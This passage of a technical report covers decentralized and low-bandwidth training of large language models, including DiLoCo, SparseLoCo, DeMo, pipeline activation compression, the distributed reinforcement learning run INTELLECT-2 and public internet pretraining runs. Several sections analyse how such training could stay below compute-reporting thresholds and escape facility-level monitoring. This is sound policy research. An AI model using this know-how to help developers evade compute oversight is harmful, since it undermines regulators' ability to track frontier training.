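That rules out home computers as DiLoCo sites for such a model, but a site with 100 chips is still small by the standards of facility-level monitoring. The chips would draw about 125 kilowatts before cooling, based on the rate Sastry and colleagues give for a large cluster. They would amount to one five-hundredth of the cluster threshold in the 2023 executive order. A small site also needs less bandwidth because it computes more slowly, which leaves more time for each transfer. With 100 H100s, 500 steps at DeepSeek's batch size would take about 35 hours, longer than the 25 hours a household connection would need for a 4-bit exchange. Computing speed and memory would therefore limit training at such a site more than the internet connection would.

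## Compressing updates and splitting the model between sites

Even when sites synchronize only once every few hundred steps, each update is as large as the model, and each site has to hold a complete copy of the model. Both requirements are obstacles to training on small, scattered machines. Researchers have compressed the pseudo-gradients to shrink the updates, and have divided the model's layers among several sites to reduce the memory each site needs.

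### Sending fewer and coarser numbers

Quantization stores each number in fewer bits. Streaming DiLoCo uses 4 bits, but simple rounding to 2 bits worked badly in the Decoupled DiLoCo tests.

Sparsification leaves most of the numbers out of an update. In top-k sparsification, a site divides its pseudo-gradient into chunks and sends only the k values in each chunk that are farthest from zero. The other sites treat the missing values as zero. The sender also has to include each value's position, which identifies the weight to change.

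With top-k alone, if a weight changes slightly in the same direction every round, its change might never be among the k largest, and the other sites would never receive it. Error feedback prevents this. Each site keeps a running total of everything it has left out and adds it to the next pseudo-gradient before selecting what to send.

Suppose a chunk has four weights and the site sends one value per round. The first pseudo-gradient is (0.10, 0.04, −0.03, 0.01), so the site sends 0.10 and keeps (0, 0.04, −0.03, 0.01). The next pseudo-gradient is (0.05, 0.04, −0.01, 0.01). The site multiplies the values it kept by 0.95, so that old information fades, and adds them to the new pseudo-gradient to get (0.05, 0.078, −0.0385, 0.0195). It now sends 0.078 for the second weight, although the first weight changed more in that round.

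Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combined quantization, top-k sparsification and error feedback with DiLoCo's inner steps, and named the result SparseLoCo. When site m finishes its inner steps, it computes:

Δₘ = θ − θₘ

aₘ = βeₘ + Δₘ

sₘ = Q(Top-k(aₘ))

eₘ ← aₘ − sₘ

Here Δₘ is the pseudo-gradient, as in DiLoCo, and eₘ holds the leftovers from earlier rounds. The number β, normally 0.95, sets how quickly they fade. Top-k keeps the largest values, Q quantizes them, and sₘ is what the site sends. Every site then averages the M updates and applies the result:

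θ ← θ − η(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / M

Q sorts the chosen values into four bins and replaces each value with the average of its bin, so 2 bits are enough to identify each value's bin. The rounding error becomes part of eₘ, and the site can correct it in a later round. This correction is probably why 2 bits are enough here when they failed in Decoupled DiLoCo. In a test on a model with 512 million parameters, the loss was 2.70 with both 2-bit and 32-bit values, but 4.79 with 1-bit values.

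SparseLoCo has no outer momentum, although Sarfi and colleagues found that removing it from DiLoCo raised the loss from 2.76 to 2.87. They argue that the leftovers serve the same purpose, since both are running totals of past pseudo-gradients. To test this, they gave each DiLoCo replica its own momentum and deleted the largest 25 percent of its entries after every round, much as SparseLoCo removes the values it has just sent. The loss stayed at 2.76. Adding top-k sparsification to DiLoCo while keeping the ordinary outer momentum worked badly, perhaps because the momentum kept repeating the few large changes that were sent.

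### The size of a compressed update

The startup Covenant AI used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the run compressed its updates more than 146-fold, a figure that follows from their published settings.

Each site sent 64 of the 4,096 values in each chunk, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position, because 12 bits can distinguish 2^12 = 4,096 positions. Without compression, the site would have sent all 4,096 values at 32 bits each.

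Compressed chunk: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

Uncompressed chunk: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

Compression: 131,072 / 896 ≈ 146

The 72 billion parameters fill about 17.6 million chunks. At 896 bits per chunk, the update is 15.8 billion bits, or about 2 gigabytes (GB), compared with 288 GB uncompressed. A household connection with a 60 Mbps upload speed could send it in about four and a half minutes instead of nearly 11 hours.

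For the DeepSeek-sized model, the same settings would give an update of about 18 GB. Uploading it from a household would take 41 minutes, compared with more than 12 hours at 4 bits per value.

Positions take up six-sevenths of the data. A perfect code would use about 7.4 bits per position and shrink the 2 GB update to 1.3 GB, but Lidin and colleagues found that getting close to this limit slowed the system too much.

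Downloads are a bigger problem than uploads. In ordinary data parallelism, machines can add gradients as they pass them along, so each machine receives about the same amount of data however many take part. SparseLoCo sites choose different positions to send, and in the 72-billion-parameter run each site downloaded every other site's update separately. With 20 contributors, that is 19 updates, or about 37 GB per round. With about 150 contributors, each site would download as much as one uncompressed update. A central server could add up the updates first, but the sum of many sparse updates is less sparse than each one alone.

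These sizes are hard to reconcile with the reported speed of the run. Lidin and colleagues give an average of 70 seconds per exchange, assuming that no site exceeded 110 Mbps for uploads or 500 Mbps for downloads. At those speeds, uploading 2 GB takes 143 seconds and downloading 37 GB takes about ten minutes. If each exchange took ten minutes, the chips would compute for about two-thirds of the time rather than the reported 94.5 percent. The contributors may have had faster links, or part of the transfer may have overlapped with training.

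### Compressing every step instead

A developer can also compress updates without reducing how often the sites synchronize. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) describes an optimizer whose workers communicate after every training step, so it has no inner steps or pseudo-gradients. Each worker adds its gradient to its own momentum, compresses the momentum and sends it.

Before choosing which values to send, DeMo applies a discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG image compression. The transform rewrites each 64 × 64 block of momentum as a combination of 4,096 wave patterns of different frequencies. The worker sends the k strongest patterns, each of which affects every weight in the block, and subtracts what it has sent from its own momentum. The remainder serves as error feedback, so DeMo doesn't need to store leftovers separately. Without the subtraction, workers kept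 sending nearly the same patterns and the model learned less well.

Peng and colleagues used DeMo to train a model with about 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using 64 H100s. With k = 16, each GPU sent 55 megabytes (MB) per step, 44 times less than the 2,417 MB for ordinary data parallelism. The DeMo model scored 2 to 4 percentage points higher than the ordinary model on three standard tests. This advantage may partly reflect the settings, because the researchers used recommended learning rates for the ordinary model. Tuning them over a full run would have cost too much.

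Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods directly on their 512-million-parameter model, with eight replicas and 10 billion tokens. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo synchronized every 15 steps. Each total below is the size of one exchange times the number of exchanges.

| Method | Values sent | Size per exchange | Exchanges | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 100% | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
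| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo at 3.12 percent nearly matched data parallelism while sending about 1/900 as much data. DeMo did worse than data parallelism in the same experiment, but not in its developers' own experiment. Both favorable results come from the teams that developed the methods, so neither is independent.

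Strong compression is harder to combine with long intervals between synchronizations. When the sites synchronized every 50 steps, SparseLoCo had a loss of 2.89 if it sent 1.56 percent of the values, the share used for the 72-billion-parameter model. DiLoCo had a loss of 2.81 at that interval, and SparseLoCo had to send at least 6.25 percent to do better. The 72-billion-parameter run synchronized every 30 steps, between the two intervals discussed here. It had no uncompressed run for comparison, so the effect of compression on its results was not measured.

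SparseLoCo also does not remove the penalty for adding replicas. At the 50-step interval, its best loss rose from 2.78 with eight replicas to 2.88 with 32. DiLoCo's rose from 2.81 to 2.93, while data parallelism had a loss of 2.69. In a larger test, with 2 billion parameters and 16 replicas, the losses were much closer: 2.34 for data parallelism, 2.36 for SparseLoCo and 2.37 for DiLoCo.

### Why memory excludes small sites

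Every SparseLoCo site has to hold the whole model, however small the update. For 72 billion parameters, the weights and AdamW's two running averages take 864 GB at 32 bits per number, which exceeds the memory of ten H100s. Lidin and colleagues expected each contributor to have at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip with more memory. The leftovers eₘ add another number per weight, but contributors could move them out of GPU memory during the inner steps.

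An owner with less memory can join a run that trains a smaller model, but a smaller model needs far more data to use the same amount of compute. Sarfi and colleagues followed a common guideline that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed compute budget. The table applies this guideline and the rule of thumb for training compute to a run of 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold.

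| Memory at each site | Largest model | Tokens needed | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 289 billion (most efficient size) | 5.8 trillion | 20 |
| Eight H100s, 640 GB | 53 billion | 31 trillion | 590 |
| One consumer card, 24 GB | 2 billion | 830 trillion | 420,000 |

These model sizes assume 12 bytes per parameter for the weights and running averages. The real limits would be lower because training also needs memory for intermediate results, although storing some numbers at lower precision would raise the limits.

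Extra data keeps improving a small model, but by less and less. Developers often accept some of this inefficiency to get a model that is cheap to run, so sites with eight H100s might still do useful work on a run of this size. The scheme is impractical for single consumer cards, which would need 56 times as many tokens as DeepSeek V3 used and would still produce only a 2-billion-parameter model. Regulators could therefore use a cluster's memory to help decide which small clusters to register.

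### Dividing the layers among sites

Small sites can train a larger model by splitting one replica between them. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage. The site with the first stage processes a group of tokens and sends the results, called activations, to the site with the next stage. After the last stage, gradients pass through the sites in reverse order.

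When a model is split between sites, the sites must exchange data at every training step, so they can't save traffic by waiting hundreds of steps between exchanges. The amount of data each site sends depends on the number of tokens and the model's width, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token between layers.

The 72-billion-parameter model shows how much data this can involve. Its width is 8,192, and each contributor processed about 393,000 tokens per inner step. If several sites had shared one contributor's replica and sent activations at 16 bits per number, each link between neighboring sites would have carried 6.4 GB in each direction per step. Over a 30-step round, that is 193 GB each way, nearly 100 times the size of the compressed update. The round's inner steps took 20 minutes, so each link would have needed about 1.3 Gbit/s in each direction to keep up.

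Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, argue that the problem becomes easier as models grow because, as with Streaming DiLoCo, computing grows faster than communication. Doubling a model's width doubles the activations for each token but roughly quadruples the calculations in each layer. They call this the square-cube law. They measured how busy older Nvidia V100 GPUs stayed when the stages communicated at 500 Mbps, with and without a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, roughly what is expected between continents.

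| Layer size | Width | GPU use, no added delay | GPU use, 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 768 | 18% | 3% |
| Extra-large | 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 82% | 60% |

Faster chips weaken this advantage because they finish their calculations sooner and then wait for the network. In a later throughput test, the system reached 92 percent of its ideal speed with low-power T4 GPUs but only 66 percent with the much faster A100s. The square-cube law therefore makes old or weak chips more useful than expected from their speed alone, but it helps much less with the latest hardware.

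SWARM also keeps a pipeline running when machines disappear. Several machines hold copies of each stage, and the software sends each group of tokens to one of them, choosing faster machines more often. If a machine fails, another with the same layers takes over its work. Every few minutes, machines can switch from a stage with spare capacity to one with a backlog. In simulations based on 32 hours of recorded machine arrivals and departures, switching every five minutes kept throughput at 96 percent of the best possible level, compared with 83 percent without switching.

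Ryabinin and colleagues trained a language model on 400 T4 GPUs that the cloud provider could withdraw at any time, using 8-bit activations and links below 200 Mbps. After about four weeks, its learning curve was similar to that of a conventional run on 128 A100s. Each step took as much computation as it would for a 13-billion-parameter model, but the model had only 1.01 billion distinct parameters because groups of 16 layers shared weights. Sharing reduced the number of gradients to exchange, so the experiment sent less data over the network than training an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model would have.

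### Confining activations to a small subspace

Activations are harder to compress than gradients. When replicas average their gradients, some of the compression errors cancel out. In a pipeline, an error in one stage's activations passes into the next stage and can grow from layer to layer.

The startup Pluralis Research tried to avoid the errors by changing the model so that its activations need fewer numbers. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, also known as Protocol Models.

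Describing a point in a room takes three numbers, but only two if the point lies on a known flat sheet. Similarly, the 4,096 numbers that represent a token in the Pluralis model can be recovered from 40 if the activations always lie in a known 40-dimensional subspace.

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, which starts with a fixed list of numbers for the token, its embedding. Pluralis restricts the last weight matrices in each layer so that everything the layers add stays within the subspace. The embeddings don't fit in it, but every site can store a fixed part of them and look up the right entry from the token's number. If x is the activation, x₀ the fixed part and U a matrix that defines the subspace, a site sends

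z = Uᵀ(x − x₀)

and the next site recovers

x = Uz + x₀.

The vector z has 40 numbers instead of 4,096, a compression of about 100-fold. The gradients sent back are compressed in the same way. The training software adjusts the subspace about once every 500 steps, and a modified AdamW helps keep the restricted weights inside it.

Ramasinghe and colleagues tested a 2-billion-parameter model with one layer on each of eight GPUs. Over simulated 80 Mbps links, the model processed 36 tokens per second without compression and 592 with it, compared with 603 over 100 Gbit/s links. After 12 hours, the compressed model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 23.01, against 23.08 for the version with fast links. At 592 tokens per second, 12 hours of training covers only about 26 million tokens, while the guideline of 20 tokens per parameter would require 40 billion.

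A smaller, 640-million-parameter model was trained on about 12 billion tokens, close to the guideline. Its perplexity on web text was 12.53 with compression and 12.61 without. The largest experiment split an 8-billion-parameter model among 64 GPUs in four regions across North America, Europe and Asia, with links of 60 to 350 Mbps. It ran as fast as the same system in one region and followed a similar learning curve, while the uncompressed version was 13 times slower.

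Later tests found that the Pluralis method substantially reduced model quality. In *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) trained models on equal numbers of tokens and compressed the activations only four- to eightfold. The Pluralis method raised the loss by 8 to 15 percent with Muon, a newer optimizer, and by 11 to 26 percent with AdamW. At 1 billion parameters and eightfold compression, the loss with Muon was 3.05, compared with 2.68 for the uncompressed model.

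Janson and colleagues propose a rival method that learns a separate subspace for each boundary between stages. It achieved a loss of 2.72 under the same conditions. Doubling its compression by replacing groups of numbers with entries from a shared codebook raised the loss only to 2.76, but the average score on four tests fell from 43.3 to 32.4, compared with 44.1 for the uncompressed model. Evidently, models with similar losses can differ greatly in what they can do after compression.

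The penalty limits how much compression a developer can use. In the 72-billion-parameter example, eightfold compression would cut the required speed of each link from 1.3 Gbps to about 160 Mbps in each direction, which is still faster than many homes can upload. Hundredfold compression would cut it to 13 Mbps, but the only evidence that this preserves quality comes from Pluralis.

### Using both kinds of compression together

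A network of small machines training a large model would need to split each replica among several sites and compress the updates between replicas. Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) tested SparseLoCo together with the Pluralis method in *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*. They divided every replica into four stages, compressed the activations eightfold and synchronized the replicas every 50 steps.

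| Parameters | Replicas | Loss with SparseLoCo alone | Loss with compressed activations added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 million | 8 | 3.07 | 3.14 | 2% |
| 512 million | 8 | 2.73 | 2.84 | 4% |
| 1 billion | 2 | 2.75 | 2.91 | 6% |

The penalty grew with model size, which is a bad sign for larger runs, but the evidence is weak because the billion-parameter test also used fewer replicas and much smaller batches. Tuning the settings at 512 million parameters reduced the loss from 2.84 to 2.82.

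Obeidi and colleagues also tried a mixture in which half the replicas stayed whole and half used compressed pipelines. This represents a run in which data centers hold complete replicas while groups of small contributors share others. At 512 million parameters, the loss was 2.82 before tuning and 2.80 after. Training on 20 percent more tokens reduced it to 2.75, close to the 2.73 of SparseLoCo alone. The uncompressed replicas helped most when the others used very strong compression.

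The researchers also found that they could drop several parts of the Pluralis method. A fixed, random subspace worked as well as one that the software adjusted, and forcing the weights into the subspace made the results worse. With ordinary AdamW and synchronization at every step, their simplified version raised the loss by only 2 percent at 512 million parameters. Janson and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study, reported increases of 14 to 16 percent for the original method with AdamW at nearly the same size and with slightly less compression. How much splitting a model raises the loss therefore seems to depend heavily on implementation details.

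The team compared losses after equal numbers of steps and only simulated the network speeds. One simulation suggested that a 70-billion-parameter model split into four stages could keep its chips busy more than 97 percent of the time over links of 100 Mbps to 1 Gbit/s. That simulation covered only speed, so it doesn't show whether the penalty, which grew between 178 million and 1 billion parameters, would keep growing up to 70 billion.

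## Reinforcement learning across scattered machines

The methods described so far are for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text and the sites have to exchange weight updates or activations. Developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, add a stage called reinforcement learning (RL). Much of this stage consists of running the model rather than updating its weights, and machines that only run the model don't need to exchange anything with each other.

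### How the loop works

Each round starts with problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions and coding exercises. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program scores them. Training machines then adjust the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, and the next round uses the new weights.

A common version of the method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares the model's attempts at the same problem with one another. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and gets four right. With one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, the average is 0.25, so each right answer scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. These differences, called advantages, determine how strongly the training software encourages or discourages each attempt. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong,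 every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A model generates one token per forward pass, so an attempt can take thousands of passes before the training machines use it. Kryś and colleagues write that the ratio of forward to backward passes can easily reach 1,000 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 in pretraining. The ratio of forward to backward computation is much lower, because a backward pass processes a whole attempt at once.

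### Why slow links are enough

Prime Intellect, the startup behind INTELLECT-1, used this division of labor in 2025 to train a model with 32 billion parameters. The company updated the weights on its own trusted cluster and let outside contributors generate the attempts (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025).

Each round required 4,096 attempts, 16 at each of 256 problems. If every attempt were 10,000 tokens long, stored at 4 bytes per token, the text from all contributors would total about 160 MB per round. In the 72-billion-parameter pretraining run, each contributor sent 2 GB per round, even after compression.

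The new weights, which travel in the other direction, are much larger. INTELLECT-2's weights were 62 GB and took an average of 14 minutes to reach all the contributors through a network of relay servers, at about 590 Mbps.

Contributors didn't have to wait for new weights, because the run used asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which machines keep generating attempts with old weights until the new ones arrive. The training cluster normally trained on attempts generated with weights two steps old. In the main experiment, it had enough checked attempts for a batch 29 minutes after each transfer finished. The transfer and this wait took 43 minutes in total, about as long as two 21-minute training steps, so the two-step delay kept the training chips almost fully busy.

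Old weights do little harm here because a correct solution is still correct even if a slightly outdated model wrote it. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that this makes delayed attempts less damaging than delayed gradients, which are corrections to weights that have since changed. When they tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters, its scores rose along the same curve with delays of up to four steps as with no delay. The model was small and the test had a limit of 2,048 tokens, so the result is weaker evidence for large models that write long answers.

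Generating also takes less memory than training. At 16 bits per weight, 32 billion parameters fill 64 GB, which fits on one H100 with a little room to spare. Training the same model with AdamW takes 384 GB to store the weights and running averages at 32 bits each.

### How much of the work contributors did

Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation took 4.5 times as much compute as training, though elsewhere in the paper they give the ratio as about four to one.

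Both figures are higher than a simple calculation would give. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, so if the training cluster had trained on every attempt, generation would have needed about a third as much compute as training.

Discarded attempts account for some of the difference. The software threw out every group of 16 attempts that all had the same score, and contributors kept generating until they had filled a batch with groups whose scores varied. The choice of problems matters for the same reason. In an earlier test with a 7-billion-parameter model, scores barely improved until the researchers removed the problems that were too easy or too hard for it.

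Chips also generate text inefficiently. Epoch AI explains that memory speed limits generation, so it takes more chip time than the backward pass despite needing fewer operations. Discarded tokens alone would explain a ratio of 4.5 only if contributors generated more than 13 tokens for each one used in training. The reported ratio may therefore partly reflect the chips' capacity rather than the operations they completed. A legal threshold based on operations could give generation much less weight than its share of the hardware would suggest.

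Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share to grow because models will succeed less often as they move on to harder problems, and so will need more attempts to produce each useful example.

### Checking work from strangers

A contributor could save money by running a smaller model or submitting made-up results. Prime Intellect's main defense was TOPLOC. As a contributor's machine generates an attempt, TOPLOC records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. A trusted validator later runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. The validator can process all the tokens together because the text already exists, so checking is up to 100 times faster than generating. Recording the fingerprints slowed generation by only about 1 percent.

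The fingerprints allow for small numerical differences between types of GPU, but they reveal whether a contributor used the wrong weights or stored them at lower precision. This could exclude some hardware. Kryś and colleagues give the example of an Apple M3 Ultra computer with 512 GB of memory, which can run the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 only if each weight takes about six bits or fewer. Its fingerprints would probably fail the check unless the organizer had sent everyone the same compressed version.

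The validators also looked for ways of cheating that would leave the fingerprints intact:

- A contributor might write the text with a cheap model and run the correct one over it once to get the fingerprints. Such text contains many tokens that the correct model considers very unlikely, which gives the trick away.
- Ending an answer early saves work. The validators rejected an attempt that stopped before the maximum length if the model had given less than a 10 percent probability to stopping there.
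- Easy problems are quicker to solve, so a fixed formula assigned the problems, based on the contributor's address, the step number and the number of earlier submissions.

Validators checked a random sample of the work, usually within a minute, and the system penalized and expelled contributors who failed. These checks let an organizer use machines it doesn't control, but they don't help an outside authority find those machines.

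### Whether the model improved

INTELLECT-2 was trained from QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model that had already been through extensive RL. Jaghouar and colleagues compared the two models on tests of competition mathematics (AIME), programming (LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and instruction following (IFEval).

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
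| AIME 2024 | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

These gains are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 2.2 points is less than one extra correct answer. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine smaller models 20 times each. They found that chance alone could move a model's score on small math tests by 5 to 15 points, and that changing the computer shifted AIME scores by up to 8 points. Jaghouar and colleagues give no margin of error for their comparison.

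Kryś and colleagues go further and say that INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than its base model, citing Hochlehnert and colleagues. The October 2025 revision of the Hochlehnert paper covers models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and doesn't include INTELLECT-2, so it supports only the more general doubt. Kryś and colleagues also say the cause is unclear, since the problem might lie in RL rather than in the scattered machines.

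The results for smaller models make that explanation plausible. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested 1.5-billion-parameter models that had learned to reason before their developers applied RL, only one, DeepScaleR, was clearly better across the tests. RL helped much more when the starting model had no such training, with one model's score on 500 math problems rising from 52 to 74.

Jaghouar and colleagues attribute their modest results to QwQ-32B's earlier RL and suggest starting from a better base model. Scores on the training problems rose significantly during the run, so the training system worked. But they had no matching run on a single cluster, so the experiment can't show whether scattering the machines made training less effective. The results also fall well short of the hopes Prime Intellect expressed in its *INTELLECT-2* launch post, where it said the new approach gave decentralized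 training its first chance of reaching state-of-the-art performance.

As of December 2025, Epoch AI considered INTELLECT-2, with more than 800 contributing machines, the largest decentralized RL run. Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3 with a larger program of fine-tuning and asynchronous RL, but in a centralized setting. Epoch AI thinks INTELLECT-3's success prepares the way for larger decentralized runs. The centralized training may also mean that a single cluster was still the easier choice, even for a company that builds software for scattered machines.

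### How predictable the method is

In 2025, Ege Erdil warned against drawing firm conclusions about how RL would affect where models are trained. "We don't know about this new paradigm of RL," he told Transformer.

INTELLECT-2 gave some support to his caution. Training became less stable as the models got larger, and in the preliminary tests the models eventually collapsed. The researchers found that one cause was a gap in the GRPO formula. GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability at the start of the step, and normally limits how far a change in that ratio can affect the update. The limit didn't apply when a token from a failed attempt had become more likely, so a token whose probability had risen a hundredfold could count a hundred times as much as usual. The researchers capped the factor at four, which removed many of the sudden spikes, but they could only delay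 the other instabilities.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also concluded in 2025 that the field still lacked reliable and scalable recipes for RL. Large developers now claim to have them. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that the recipe behind its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 "sustains long, log-linear performance improvement", which normally means that each doubling of effort adds about the same gain. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show that the recipe would work on scattered machines. If the pattern is general, though, developers will have a reason to keep multiplying the compute they use for RL, and much of that compute could go to generating attempts.

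### What a monitor would see

A machine generating attempts does nearly the same thing as one answering customers' questions. Both hold a finished copy of the model, receive prompts and write text. INTELLECT-2 used vLLM, a standard program for serving models, to generate its attempts. A data center full of such machines would probably look like an ordinary AI service from outside, and a company could move machines between customers and training as demand changed.

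A service can keep the same weights for weeks, while an INTELLECT-2 contributor needed a new 62 GB copy about every 20 minutes. Someone with access to the network traffic could notice these downloads, but satellite images and electricity records wouldn't show them.

Only a small share of the machines need fast connections to each other. At INTELLECT-2's ratio of 4.5 to 1, a run with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 18,000 of them in the training cluster. That cluster would draw about 23 MW before cooling, well below the size at which Epoch AI's coverage of data centers becomes patchy. Under the 2023 executive order's cluster threshold of about 50,000 H100-equivalents, the whole run could have used about 275,000 before the training cluster had to be reported. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that developers might also divide the training itself, by merging separately trained models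 or using DiLoCo, but they haven't tested this for reasoning models.

Scattered machines can also produce examples for ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate finished solutions. Prime Intellect has done this in a project called SYNTHETIC-2. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that fine-tuning on solutions from larger models gave more dependable gains than RL, so scattered machines remain a problem for monitors even if the doubts about RL are right.

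Very large models are harder to train this way. MAI-Thinking-1 uses 35 billion parameters per token but has 1 trillion in total. At 16 bits each, the full trillion take up 2 terabytes, the memory of 25 H100s. Sending them at INTELLECT-2's average speed would take seven and a half hours, or more than 20 of its training steps, compared with the four-step delay the researchers tested. Organizers would need faster links, longer steps or a way to compress the weights.

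RL also depends on a strong base model, which someone has to pretrain first. A monitor of large facilities could still detect the pretraining if it takes place in one. That is little help once a developer has released the weights, as with QwQ-32B.

Scattering the work also doesn't reduce the total amount of computing. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication methods change how developers can use chips without reducing the number they need, and therefore expect the largest companies to stay ahead. An organizer who wants to match a large company's RL run with contributed machines still needs a comparable amount of hardware, or more if the machines are slower or often offline.

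## What public training runs over the internet have achieved

INTELLECT-2 started from a model that another company had pretrained. A few startups have used contributed machines to pretrain language models from scratch. Pretraining is a harder test of low-communication training, because the machines have to keep exchanging weight updates or activations for weeks.

The table lists the main runs, with FLOP totals estimated using the rule of thumb for training compute. In an "approved" run, the organizer chose the contributors, and in an "open" run, anyone with suitable hardware could apply or join.

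| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Hardware per participant | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Oct.–Nov. 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 30 in total, up to 14 servers at once | 8 H100s per server | Approved |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | – | – | Approved |
| Covenant-72B | Published March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 in total, about 24 at once on average | At least 8 B200s | Open |
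| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8 billion | – | – | – | Mixed, including gaming cards | Open |
| Pluralis-13B | Sept. 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | – | Mixed, including gaming cards | Open |

### Six weeks of training on three continents

INTELLECT-1 ran from October 10 to November 22, 2024. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), 30 companies and individuals lent servers with eight H100s each. The run began with four servers and had 14 at its peak, in up to eight data centers across North America, Europe and Asia. Its total compute was equivalent to about 45 H100s running continuously for six weeks, compared with 112 H100s at the peak.

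Each server held a replica and trained it with DiLoCo for 100 inner steps, which took about 38 minutes. The servers then exchanged pseudo-gradients at 8 bits per value. The time for each exchange depended on how far apart they were:

| Location of servers | Median exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 96% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 86% |
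| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83% |

Some of the global exchanges took twice as long as the median. The servers passed data around a ring, so the slowest link limited the speed of the whole exchange, and a fast link could suddenly become slow for no apparent reason. A background program therefore kept measuring the bandwidth between servers and rearranged the ring to avoid the slowest links.

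The software also had to handle servers joining and leaving during training. Each server sent a signal every two seconds, and the software removed any server that sent none for six seconds. This worked for single failures, but when four of 12 servers disappeared at once, training became unstable and the team restarted from a saved copy. When a new server joined, all the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model. The team had a way to avoid this pause, but it caused small jumps in the loss, and new servers joined only every few days.

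### How good the models are

INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects on which random guessing scores 25 percent. Meta's LLaMA-13B, a 2023 model trained with about 1.3 times as much compute, scored 46.9 percent. INTELLECT-1 compares better on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, where it is about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute.

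Consilience 40B, from the startup Nous Research, used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and synchronized with the DeMo optimizer, but it scored lower on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues gave both models. Its MMLU score of 24.2 was no better than guessing. They tested a checkpoint from the project's first run and described the project as still under way, so the scores may understate what the project can achieve. The cause of the low scores could be the data, the training settings or the optimizer, and the tests don't show which.

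Covenant-72B did much better. Lidin and colleagues compared it with LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model from Meta, and K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the open-source project LLM360. Both were trained on conventional clusters.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
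| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| OpenBookQA (applying science facts) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |

Covenant-72B scores highest of the three models on MMLU and ARC-Easy, second on ARC-Challenge and lowest on the other four tests. That is a respectable result given that it used the least compute.

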